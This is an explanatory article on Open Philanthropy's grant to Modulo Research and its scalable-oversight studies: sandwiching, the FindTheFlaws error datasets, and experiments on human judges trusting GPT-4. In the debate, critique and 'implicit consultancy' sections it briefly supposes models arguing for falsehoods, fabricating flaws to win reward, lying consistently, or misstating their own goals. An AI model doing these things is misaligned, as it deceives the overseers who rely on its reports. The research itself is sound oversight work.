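# Open Philanthropy's grant to Modulo Research for scalable oversight research

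## The 2023 grant and the problem it addressed

In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $408,255 over two years to Modulo Research, a small group led by the cognitive scientist Gabriel Recchia. The money was for "sandwiching experiments, dataset development, and capability evaluations" with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Most of this work falls under scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check unaided. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do but less than the experts who grade the result. Two 2025 papers acknowledge the funding. One presents datasets of errors marked by experts, and the other reports two experiments with human judges.

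Open Philanthropy announced its change of name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, after both papers had appeared (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Aggregators of grant data date the Modulo grant to August 2023, but the month is not certain. Open Philanthropy's grants list placed Modulo next to a malaria drug trial at Purdue University, and *Purdue University — Imatinib Trial for Drug-Resistant Malaria* (Good Ventures, 2023) dates that award to August 2023. (Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's founding partner, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.) If the list is in date order, the Modulo grant was made in August or very close to it.

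Open Philanthropy also recommended two contracts, together worth $126,250 over two years, with Surge AI, a company that hires people to label data for AI developers. Surge was to help Recchia produce data points for sandwiching experiments and capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Open Philanthropy does not usually publish contractor agreements, and it updated the amount for these contracts in March 2024. The grant and contracts total $534,505, assuming neither sum includes the other.

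Open Philanthropy published almost nothing else about the grant. It did not explain its choice, name a staff investigator, set milestones, or mention debate, a much-discussed oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. The three stated purposes are therefore the only public standard for judging the work, and they are loose, since nearly any dataset or test of a language model would satisfy the second and third.

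Modulo's grant was large compared with Open Philanthropy's other grants for scalable oversight research. Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for a dataset of questions that non-experts cannot answer even with internet access. Researchers can use such questions to test whether an AI system leads people to the right answer or misleads them. The description resembles GPQA, a well-known set of "Google-proof" science questions, but Open Philanthropy named no dataset, so the match is only a guess. Three university researchers received $100,000 each for empirical and theoretical work: Samet Oymak (*University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research*), Dimitris Papailiopoulos (*University of Wisconsin Madison Scalable Oversight Research*) and Jason Lee (*Princeton University Scalable Oversight Research*). These four grants total $370,000, less than Modulo's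 grant alone. Open Philanthropy spent far more elsewhere in AI, including $2,911,324 for AI trends research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### When the rater cannot check the answer

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgement. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. This assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, a rater without medical training might compare two replies about whether two drugs are safe together, and prefer a fluent but wrong reply to a hesitant but correct one. Training would then reward fluency over accuracy. Hiring more raters does not help much if they all lack the same knowledge, because they make similar mistakes, which do not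 average out.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, defines the tasks that need scalable oversight as those people struggle to evaluate. It also raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system trained with scalable oversight methods appears to misbehave. The system may be at fault, or the overseer may have misunderstood a good answer, and it is hard for her to tell which.

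Researchers can't tell whether a method of oversight works if nobody can check the answers. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using questions that are too hard for the participants but that other people can answer.

Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 two-choice chemistry questions correctly, and a non-expert working alone answers 55 correctly. An expert has written an answer key, which the non-expert never sees. She questions the model and decides each time whether to accept its answer or choose the other one. If she accepts every answer, she scores 75 without having overseen anything. To beat that, she has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. If she rejects 15 of the model's 25 wrong answers and 10 of its 75 right ones, she scores 65 + 15 = 80. If she rejects 20 right answers instead of 10, she scores 70, which is worse than if she had accepted every answer.

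The same sum works for any model. Let *p* be the share of questions the model gets right, *d* the share of its errors that the judge detects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly rejects. Her score is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is higher than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*d* is larger than *pf*. With a model that is right 75% of the time, she must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With a model that is right 95% of the time, she must be more than nineteen times as likely. So it gets harder to add anything as the model improves, even if its remaining errors are no subtler than before.

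The researchers use the answer key only at the end, to score the judge's verdicts. They can then repeat the exercise with a different protocol, or fixed procedure for how the judge uses AI help, and compare the scores.

The simplest protocol is free conversation with the model. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) points out that debate is a demanding test because it puts even a normally helpful model under pressure to make the best case it can for a wrong answer. In critique, an AI system lists the faults it finds in its own or another system's answer, and the judge weighs them. Consultancy serves mainly as a comparison for debate. One AI system argues to the judge for an answer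 assigned by the experimenters, which is right half the time. The judge therefore learns nothing from which side the consultant takes, and no opponent points out the flaws in its arguments.

### From a blog post to an experiment

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which later funded Recchia's experiments, proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her starting example was GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. She argued that it had been trained on so much text about illness that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, yet by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to practise closing this gap between what a model could do and what people could get it to do. She set aside games such as Go, where a program can far surpass human players, because the rules determine exactly who won. She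 focused instead on "fuzzy" tasks like health advice, which have no such exact signal of success and where the model might outdo both the people demonstrating the task and the people rating its answers.

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy when she wrote this, but she was not speaking for it. She wrote that the organisation was "very uncertain whether to prioritize this" and was not seeking grant applications on the topic. When a reader asked why, she replied that she and her colleagues did not yet know how promoting such research compared with other uses of their time and money. About two years later, Open Philanthropy funded Modulo to do this kind of research.

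Readers of Cotra's post raised objections that still apply to this kind of research. One worried that the problem would prove too easy, because researchers could get expert medical advice out of GPT-3 just by training it on a lot of expert medical advice. That would defeat the purpose, since no such data exists for questions that no expert can answer. In her replies, Cotra endorsed a strict rule that experts and their data stay out of the training process entirely, and said she should have stressed this more. Another commenter thought the problem was very old and mostly unsolved. In the commenter's example, a business owner who doesn't know contract law hires a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants, and the contract usually comes out worse than one written by an owner who is also a lawyer. A related worry was that human feedback would select for work that looks good to supervisors without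 being good. Cotra broadly agreed about the danger, but expected the most impressive results to come from going beyond plain human feedback.

Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, ran a first test of the proposal, and Anthropic published the results on 4 November 2022. In the full design, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably, and experts inspect the result only after that. The aim is a technique that lets the non-experts succeed at the first attempt, because in real use no expert would be available to correct them. In this first test, however, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced live experts.

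The researchers used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice exams, at levels from high school to professional, and many need specialist knowledge. QuALITY consists of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which an educated adult could answer after reading for 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers allowed five minutes. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested turning capable people into non-experts in this way, by giving them too little time. Surge AI, the company that later contracted to supply Recchia's data, recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour. At that rate, the $126,250 in Recchia's contracts would cover at most about 6,300 hours, and fewer after Surge's own charges or if specialists did the work.

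The participants answered 100 questions with a chat assistant that had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then 100 different questions without it. Their accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 written-out chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
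| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model beat the model's own best performance by about ten points on both tasks, and beat unaided people by 18 points on one and 28 on the other. They could not have done this by copying the model's direct answers, which would have scored under 60. Participants' notes suggest that on QuALITY they asked the assistant for a quotation from the story and then checked it against the text. On MMLU, where there was no text to check, they seem to have looked for inconsistency by asking the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation in between. Overseeing a model may be easier in this respect than overseeing a lawyer, because a business owner cannot wipe her lawyer's memory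 and ask again.

These figures are from 2022. Newer models have caught up with the expert estimate on MMLU, so repeating the experiment today would require harder questions, on which a model still scores between non-experts and experts. The sample was also tiny, with only four people per task counted in the results. The researchers excluded one participant in each group who had done very well unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), reasoning that people who outperform the model are not non-experts. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. This seems to have mattered little, as accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

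The results for confidence were less encouraging than those for accuracy. Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, somewhat more than it raised their accuracy. The combined vote of the four assisted participants reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right, which left about 16 wrong. One participant found it useful to ask the assistant for facts and definitions first, to avoid getting "primed into believing false answers". Recchia's group studied this danger in 2025, when it reanalysed this experiment alongside its own.

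## The FindTheFlaws datasets, March 2025

Bowman and colleagues scored their participants against an answer key, which showed how often their final answers were right but not whether someone who rejected the model's answer had found the actual mistake in it. In March 2025, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues released *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets for testing whether people can find such mistakes. The datasets contain questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, each with at least one long worked solution. Experts marked solutions, or single sentences within them, as correct or flawed, and most of the flawed ones come with a description of the error or a note of where it occurs.

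### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose a ten-step solution to a physics problem goes wrong at step seven, but a judge rejects it because she mistakenly objects to step three. If the researchers record only her verdict, they will mark her as correct. By guessing at random, she would reach the right verdict half the time but identify the faulty step only one time in ten.

Recchia and colleagues pointed out that most experiments on scalable oversight had recorded only verdicts. They were concerned that a judge can reach good verdicts through habits that have little to do with the real errors. For example, a judge who distrusts hesitant prose will do well as long as the wrong answers are the hesitant ones, but badly once harder questions lead to fluent mistakes.

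Knowing where the real error lies matters a lot for debate research. If judges become less accurate as questions get harder, they may only be finding the arguments harder to follow, while honest debaters still win more often than dishonest ones. Or honest debaters may have lost their advantage, in which case debaters trained to win will learn to argue for falsehoods. The second possibility is much worse, but the judges' scores could look the same either way. A researcher who knows where the error is can check whether the winning debater pointed to it or invented a different one.

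Critique has a similar weakness. If developers reward a model whenever its criticism leads a judge to reject a bad answer, the model can earn the reward by making up faults. The same problem may arise in prover-verifier games, in which a strong model (the prover) writes solutions that a weaker one (the verifier) checks. If people find the prover's solutions harder to check as the problems get harder, the problems may need more complicated arguments, or the prover may be relying more on plausible but wrong ones.

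Other benchmarks had marked errors inside solutions before FindTheFlaws. A revised version of the paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, cites several that the 2025 version left out, mostly in mathematics and logic. The closest is FELM, which locates and explains factual errors in several subjects. FindTheFlaws is larger, its questions need specialist knowledge, and its errors are generally serious enough to make the final answer wrong. It still addressed a gap in the existing benchmarks, but a smaller one than the 2025 version implied.

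### Building the datasets

Four of the five datasets adapt existing question sets, and CELS is new. The sizes below come from both versions of the paper. "Reliable" items are those that expert reviewers considered unambiguous and ready to use.

| Dataset | Subject | Full size | Reliable | Who wrote the flawed material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Applying theorems | 95 questions | 95 | A language model |
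| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced science | 198 questions | 191 | Human experts |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exams | 319 questions | 222 | A language model |
| Python650 | Programming | 648 programs | 633 | A language model (arguments about the programs) |
| CELS | Law, surgery, Lojban | 452 arguments | 372 | A language model |

Each question in Modified TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond Plus has one correct and one flawed solution, both divided into steps, and a label identifies the first wrong step. For Adversarial MedQA, the researchers favoured exam questions that models tend to get wrong, and clinicians then assessed the models' answers. Of the 222 reliably assessed answers, 62 are correct and 160 are flawed, so a judge who rejected every answer would be right 72% of the time.

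Python650 also includes two model-written arguments about a given program, one that it solves its problem and one that it does not, along with expert assessments of the arguments. Researchers can therefore test whether a judge spots bad arguments about programs as well as bad programs.

CELS has the most detailed annotations. It contains four model-written solutions to each question, and experts assessed all 4,843 sentences. For the tests, the researchers used only sentences that a majority of annotators had called either correct or flawed. By the counts in the 2026 version, this left 3,256 of the 4,022 sentences in the reliable arguments, so about a fifth had no majority for either label. The law portion has only 40 arguments about ten questions, so a model that happens to know two or three of the legal rules involved could look much better than it is. Recchia and colleagues acknowledged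 that the error bars for law were very large and left law out of the 2026 charts.

A more general objection is that models wrote many of the flaws on request. These flaws may differ from the mistakes a model makes when it is trying to be right, or would make if it were trying to deceive someone. The researchers conceded this but replied that people had reviewed the requested flaws, sometimes rewriting them, and that domain experts had validated the errors. On its project page, Modulo Research adds that most of the flaws were meant to be hard to detect, though their difficulty varies a lot. The objection does not apply to Adversarial MedQA, where the model made every error while trying to answer. It is also weaker for research on debate, because a debater assigned the wrong side also has to produce a bad argument on request. But such a debater may have been trained to win, while the models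 that wrote these flaws were only prompted.

### Why Lojban?

Lojban, an unusual subject beside surgery and contract law, is a language that enthusiasts have developed since 1987. Its grammar is based on simple rules and partly inspired by predicate logic. Its sentence structure is unambiguous and software can check it, according to *Lojban*, the home page of the Logical Language Group, the non-profit that publishes the official reference grammar.

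These features suit a sandwiching experiment. Hardly anyone in the general public knows any Lojban, so it is easy to recruit people who lack expertise in it. Models are trained on far less Lojban than English, which makes them more likely to get it wrong. Yet an expert can often settle a question by citing a rule, which is harder in law, where competent lawyers may disagree.

Software cannot replace the expert, however, because it checks only structure. *Mi klama le zarci* means "I go to the market", and *le zarci cu klama mi* means "the market goes to me". Both are grammatical, so the software would miss a translation that confused them. Lojban is also less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. Usage has shifted over the years, including that of the common articles *lo* and *le*, and reviewers accepted only 120 of the 192 Lojban arguments as reliable, a bigger loss than in any other part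 of the collection.

### Rejecting an answer and naming its error

The researchers gave each model a question and a solution, and asked whether the solution was correct or flawed and what errors it contained. They scored the response in two ways. The match task tests whether the model's label agrees with the experts' label. The error-grading task uses only flawed solutions and tests whether the model identifies the same error as the experts. In CELS, the models did both tasks sentence by sentence.

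For the match task the usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1. If a judge accepts *a* correct solutions and *b* flawed ones, and wrongly rejects *c* correct ones, then

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).

FindTheFlaws tested five models in early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All five are now well behind the best models, so their scores reflect model performance at that time.

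On the medical questions, the models often rejected a flawed answer without identifying the error the clinicians had found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected about 90 of the 160 flawed answers but named the error in only about 58, so roughly a third of its rejections lacked the clinicians' reason. Llama did much worse, rejecting about 38 and naming the error in 8. Most of its correct rejections would count as successes only in a test that ignored the reasons.

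These counts may slightly understate the models' performance. Where several clinicians had described an error in Adversarial MedQA, the researchers used only the main annotator's description, so a model that found a different but real fault would get no credit. This could explain some of the 32 that Claude missed, but it seems unlikely to explain why Llama usually failed to find the error.

On the science questions in GPQA Diamond Plus, o3-mini had the opposite problem. It caught about 183 of the 191 flawed solutions but also rejected about 85 of the 191 correct ones, giving it an F1 of about 0.70. Suppose o3-mini judged another model's answers to two-choice questions with the same error rates, and switched to the other option whenever it rejected an answer. If the other model was right 75% of the time, the final answers would be right only about 66% of the time. By the formula for a judge's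 score given earlier, o3-mini would help only if the other model was right less than about 68% of the time.

The ranking of the models also changed with the task and subject. GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini at telling correct from flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus, but worse at identifying the errors. In law, o3-mini did unusually badly and the Claude models did well.

Recchia and colleagues used a model to grade the named errors because comparing thousands of descriptions by hand would have been slow. They called this grader Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gave the technical identifier of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 2026 version repeats the mismatch. Both models were among the five being tested, so in either case the grader assessed its own answers as well as the other models'. The researchers acknowledged that the grader might favour certain styles of explanation. Such a bias could easily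 reorder models with similar scores, but it would have to be enormous to produce a gap like 58 against 8.

### How the experts did

The researchers also had human experts do the same tasks for several datasets. The table gives these human baselines from the 2026 version, with the error-grading scores converted into counts.

| Material | Match F1 | Errors named as in the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
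| Adversarial MedQA (one clinician) | 0.548 | 55 of 160 |
| Python650, arguments about programs | 0.890 | 377 of 633 |
| Python650, right verdict but wrong reason | – | 83 of 314 |
| CELS law | 0.907 | 115 of 196 |
| CELS Lojban (one expert) | 0.921 | 85 of 98 |
| CELS surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 0.940 | 33 of 39 |

The third row covers arguments that correctly say whether a program works but misdescribe its errors. The experts named the flaw only about a quarter of the time. Models often missed these flaws too, and Recchia and colleagues concluded that a faulty argument is easier to catch when its conclusion is wrong. This is a problem for oversight, because a judge who checks less carefully once the conclusion looks right will miss bad reasoning. The researchers also suggested that the experts may have scored low because skilled programmers describe the same fault in different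 ways or disagree about which fault matters.

Disagreement is an even bigger problem in medicine. In the 2025 version, the clinician baseline for the match task was 0.577, against 0.842 for o3-mini. This gap does not necessarily mean that the model was better than doctors at checking medical answers, though the clinician's score was low. On the 2026 figures, calling every answer correct would give an F1 of 0.437, not far below the clinician's 0.548.

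However, clinicians agreed with each other on only 51.8% of the "reliable" questions, or about 115 of 222. If two doctors often disagree, one will score badly whenever the other's answers are the standard. Agreement was higher across all 319 questions, at 60.8%, which implies that the clinicians agreed on about 79 (81%) of the 97 questions that the reviewers left out. "Reliable" means that reviewers thought the question and its options were clear, but a clear question can still be so hard that doctors disagree on the answer.

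The researchers replied that they had based the reference labels on the views of several clinicians, and that a panel might also have set a higher baseline than one person. That is a fair defence of the labels, but it weakens the comparison with o3-mini, which only had to beat one person. The model may also have had an advantage because MedQA had been public since 2021, so some of the questions could have been in its training data.

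Lojban was the only subject in which the human expert clearly beat every model in early 2025, with an F1 of 0.921 against at most 0.765. Of the newer models in the 2026 version, only OpenAI's o3 came close to the expert. But the expert judged only 20 arguments, or 181 usable sentences, while the models judged 1,047 sentences. The expert's sample also had a larger share of correct sentences, which makes a high F1 easier to get. Someone who called every sentence correct would score 0.63 on the expert's sample and 0.55 on the models'. That difference is about half the expert's lead, so the lead is probably real but smaller than it looks. The surgery baseline also uses 20 arguments, and its error-grading score is based on only 39 flawed sentences.

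Modified TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond Plus had no human baseline. The researchers showed a model the correct and flawed solutions together, asked it to describe the first error, and compared its description with the reference label. The model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the text of the 2025 version but o3-mini in a figure caption, so it is unclear which one was used. The 2026 version uses o3 throughout. Even when shown the correct solution, o3 matched the label in only about 150 of 191 GPQA Diamond Plus solutions and 86 of 95 in Modified TheoremQA. Some of the misses must be o3's errors, but others may come from debatable labels or from the grading model, so even a perfect judge may not be able to get a perfect score on these two datasets.

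The datasets can be used for this even if the best models can solve them. An experimenter can use a weak model such as Llama as the judge, a stronger one as the system under supervision, and the experts' labels to score the result. The two models must differ in ability and the labels must be sound, so the disagreement among clinicians is a more serious weakness than o3-mini's high scores. Recchia's group later used the 222 medical questions and 30 of the Lojban ones as two-choice questions to test a model in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

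## The experiments with human judges, July 2025

*Confirmation bias*, which Recchia and colleagues released in July 2025, reports two experiments in which people judged answers from a model they knew was usually but not always right. In both, people did no better on average than if they had accepted every answer. The paper also reanalyses the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers did the fieldwork long before the paper came out. Study 1 used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and they consulted the software for its Lojban questions on 26 June 2023, about two months before the likely date of the grant. So they had probably started preparing Study 1 before the grant, and may have finished it. The first instructions for Study 2 seem to date from late 2023, because they mention a link sent on 30 November and forbid the use of Bard and Bing Chat, names that Google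 and Microsoft had dropped by early 2024. Google's search suggestions in one participant's screen recording include "Longlegs (2024 film)" and a British Olympic athlete, so part of the work probably took place in the summer of 2024.

### Knowing when to defer

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people using a chat assistant had done better than both the assistant alone and unaided people, and Recchia's group wanted to know how. On the factual questions from MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The reading questions from QuALITY showed no such pattern.

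Recchia and colleagues suggested that people had answered the MMLU questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. This would raise scores without anyone having to spot a mistake, but it would stop helping once models improved enough to know everything the judge knows.

The published scores fit this explanation surprisingly well. Unaided participants got 57.2% of the four-option questions right. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they must have known the answers to a share *k* of the questions, where

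*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.572,

which makes *k* about 43%. Suppose they deferred on the other 57%, and the model got 57.2% of those right, as it did overall. The total would be about 76%, and the real figure was 75.4%. This calculation is generous, since it assumes that people know exactly what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they find hard. For QuALITY it gives 72%, against a real score of 76.8%, so something else probably helped there.

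The message counts are weaker evidence. Harder questions lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. All four participants answered the same 100 questions, so the researchers could have compared long and short conversations about the same question, but their reported regression adjusts for neither the question nor the participant. It also treats about 400 answers from four people as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Someone who simply defers needs only one message, but Bowman and colleagues found that MMLU conversations averaged 10.9 turns, counting both sides, and two resets. Participants were evidently trying to do more than defer, even if deferring would have worked just as well.

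### Open consultancy

In ordinary consultancy, the AI system argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it prefers. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 75%. A new protocol therefore has to beat a much higher baseline to show that it is useful.

The term comes from *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), which describes a stricter version where developers train the system to make its answers as convincing as possible. If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, even a system that would prefer to deceive the judge gets more reward by arguing for the truth. One commenter doubted that non-experts would find the truth more convincing. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of three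 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a judge who saw only one might accept it. Another warned that judges might stop paying attention once the model seems trustworthy.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used the term more loosely, for any set-up in which the system picks its own side, whether or not it was trained to persuade. Recchia's group used the term in the same way. Its consultants were ordinary models without training in persuasion, so they were easier to beat than Roger's would have been.

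### Study 1: questioning GPT-3.5

The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, one apiece on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants first gave a probability for each option, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. They could not look anything up. Their instructions included the tactics that had seemed to help Bowman's participants, such as resetting the conversation and asking again. Before they began, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

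The judges' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still significantly below the model's own 75% (*p* = .007). Judges who had read the two arguments scored 73%, and those who hadn't scored 69%. Only the 69% was significantly below the model's score, but the planned test found no significant difference in improvement between the two groups.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. The overall score of 71% implies that participants also got wrong about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, including any on which they finished at exactly 50%, which counted as wrong. They therefore corrected about 38% of the model's wrong answers but got wrong about 18% of the questions it had answered correctly. The first rate is about twice the second, and it had to be more than three times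 the second for participants to improve on a model that is right 75% of the time.

Some of the 72 successes involved luck. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Four people seem to have chosen the right option by mistake, six learned nothing useful, one broke the rules by consulting an outside source, and one already knew the answer. In the other 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or did both. Recchia and colleagues pointed out that catching contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or one that could lie consistently.

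The two arguments did seem to help on the questions that the model had got wrong, where people who had read them were significantly more accurate (*p* < .001). Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with AI judges. But Recchia's group had not planned this comparison, and the result might only mean that the arguments made people trust the model less in general. Someone who began undecided would typically have ended about 74% confident in the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. The researchers found no sign that the arguments made people better at telling when to trust the model. The readers' final probabilities were also less accurate overall by the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, because the model was usually right and they trusted it less.

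Offering money made no significant difference either. Half of the participants knew they could earn £6 if GPT-3.5 improved by at least ten percentage points on 72 other questions when it imitated their way of questioning. Nobody earned the bonus, which required a score of 85%. The best result was 84.9%, and the best of 192 attempts could easily reach that level by luck. A bonus for answering correctly would have been a better test of whether money helps.

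### Study 2: twenty minutes of research

People have little chance to check an answer in seven minutes without outside sources. For Study 2, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork and gave each one 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, participants recorded their confidence, read a step-by-step answer by GPT-4, and recorded their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

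Half of the participants also received research guidelines from GPT-4, listing six questions to look into, each with a priority. In one Lojban item, participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, and the top guidelines were to look up *klaku* (to weep) and *krixa* (to cry out).

The guidelines did not improve accuracy:

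| | People | With guidelines | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 67 | 72% | 74% | .027 |
| Wave 2 | 39 | 75% | 74% | .54 |
| Both waves | 106 | 73% | 74% | .19 |

This is a fairly informative null result. The researchers designed the study to detect a gain of about eight percentage points, but scores varied so little between people that even a two-point gain looks unlikely on these questions. A planned secondary analysis found that people with guidelines made slightly less progress towards the right answer (*p* = .010).

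Better guidelines might still help. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked experts which guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The experts approved 28 of 72 (39%), and only 4 of the 18 for Lojban. A participant who followed all six guidelines for a question could have spent most of her time on irrelevant points.

In the first wave, the guidelines may also have left people less time for research. The researchers told participants to start their 20-minute timers before opening the question, so those with guidelines had more to read while the clock was running. In the second wave, participants started the timer after reading. The researchers also offered them a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, explicitly allowed them to spend more than 20 minutes on a question, though few did, and let them stop once further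 searching seemed pointless, instead of spending any spare time checking GPT-4's claims. Everyone received an extra $20 for learning the instructions and had to explain their reasoning, which in the first wave had been optional and earned a $100 bonus. One or more of these changes could explain why the guidelines did no apparent harm in the second wave. Chance could also explain it, since the second wave was small and the published figures don't show a clear difference between the two waves.

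The base rate was $17.50 per question, or $840 per person. For 106 people that comes to about $89,000, more than a fifth of Modulo's grant if the grant covered it. Bonuses would have added roughly $20,000 to $27,000, before any fees to Upwork. Payments to participants in Study 1 came to about £3,500. These totals are estimates from the stated rates, because neither Modulo nor Open Philanthropy has published a budget.

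### Ten people without AI

The researchers also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers or guidelines. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but GPT-4's answers still seem to have affected individual scores. The ten people's scores ranged from 24 to 43 out of 48, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. Their standard deviation was about six questions, compared with only about two for people who saw GPT-4's answers without guidelines. The most likely reason is that most people who saw the answers followed them most of the time and so scored close to GPT-4's 36, which probably raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones.

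Ten people are too few to settle this. A different ten could plausibly have averaged anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The researchers also added this group outside their original plan and did not assign people to it at random, so the ten may have differed from the others in ability or motivation.

### Was it confirmation bias?

The paper's title refers to a rise in participants' confidence. After doing their research, they trusted GPT-4's answer more than they had just after reading it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But when the answer was wrong, the research left them further from the truth on average. This also happened in the second wave, when participants could earn hundreds of dollars for accuracy.

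Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In their view, people may have become more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, someone who confirms that an answer defines a legal term correctly may trust its verdict more, even if it applies the term wrongly.

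Some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If she finds no contradiction, she should raise her confidence to about 83%, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong. If she finds one, she should lower it to about 27%. Her confidence in wrong answers would then average about 60%, down from 75%. In Study 2, participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they must have misjudged the evidence they found.

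That does not prove that they favoured evidence for GPT-4's answer. On some hard questions, the pages a non-expert can find may support the wrong option. GPT-4 learned from similar pages and could have made the same mistake as a result. The law and surgery questions also came from exam preparation books, where the wrong options are meant to tempt people. Only 12 questions had wrong answers from GPT-4, so a few misleading ones could have a large effect on the average.

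Participants' comments fit both explanations. One who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." She may have searched one-sidedly, or there may have been little support for Option B to find. Another wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", and explained that AI is usually right. He could have deferred to the AI in this way without any bias in how he read the evidence.

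A randomly assigned group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer could have distinguished between these explanations. If its members had also moved towards the wrong option on those 12 questions, misleading evidence would be the most likely explanation. If they had moved towards the right one, GPT-4's answer would be the cause. The ten people without AI are the closest to such a group, but the published results don't give their scores on the 12 questions. Those scores can't be worked out from their overall average, because someone who got 8 of the 12 and 27 of the other 36 would have the same total as someone who got 3 and 32.

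The rise in confidence is therefore well supported, at least for these questions, but confirmation bias is a plausible but untested explanation for it. Recchia and colleagues were more cautious in some respects in the version of the paper they published in AAAI's proceedings in March 2026. Although they still presented confirmation bias as a finding, they treated Study 1 as preliminary work, said that the null results reveal little about scalable oversight in general, and acknowledged that the bias may not carry over to stronger protocols or expert judges.

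Whichever explanation is right, the researchers had a broader worry, which they called "implicit consultancy". A judge who knows or can guess the model's answer may lean towards it before any oversight protocol begins. For example, someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows what it will claim, and may believe it because the model is so often right about other things. An experiment that hides the model's preferred answer from the judge would miss this problem. Recchia and colleagues suggested that other researchers could reproduce it by showing judges the model's usual answer first. Neither study measured how much a guessed answer sways people, because everyone in the main groups could see or ask for the real one.

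### Copying the best researchers

Recchia's group also hoped to teach models the methods of the most successful human judges. The two best performers in Study 2 were among the ten people without AI. The researchers turned their screen recordings into written logs of the searches they made and the pages they read. The first program for this captured less than a third of the events in three test videos. A simpler one, which used a small OpenAI model to transcribe the screen, worked much better.

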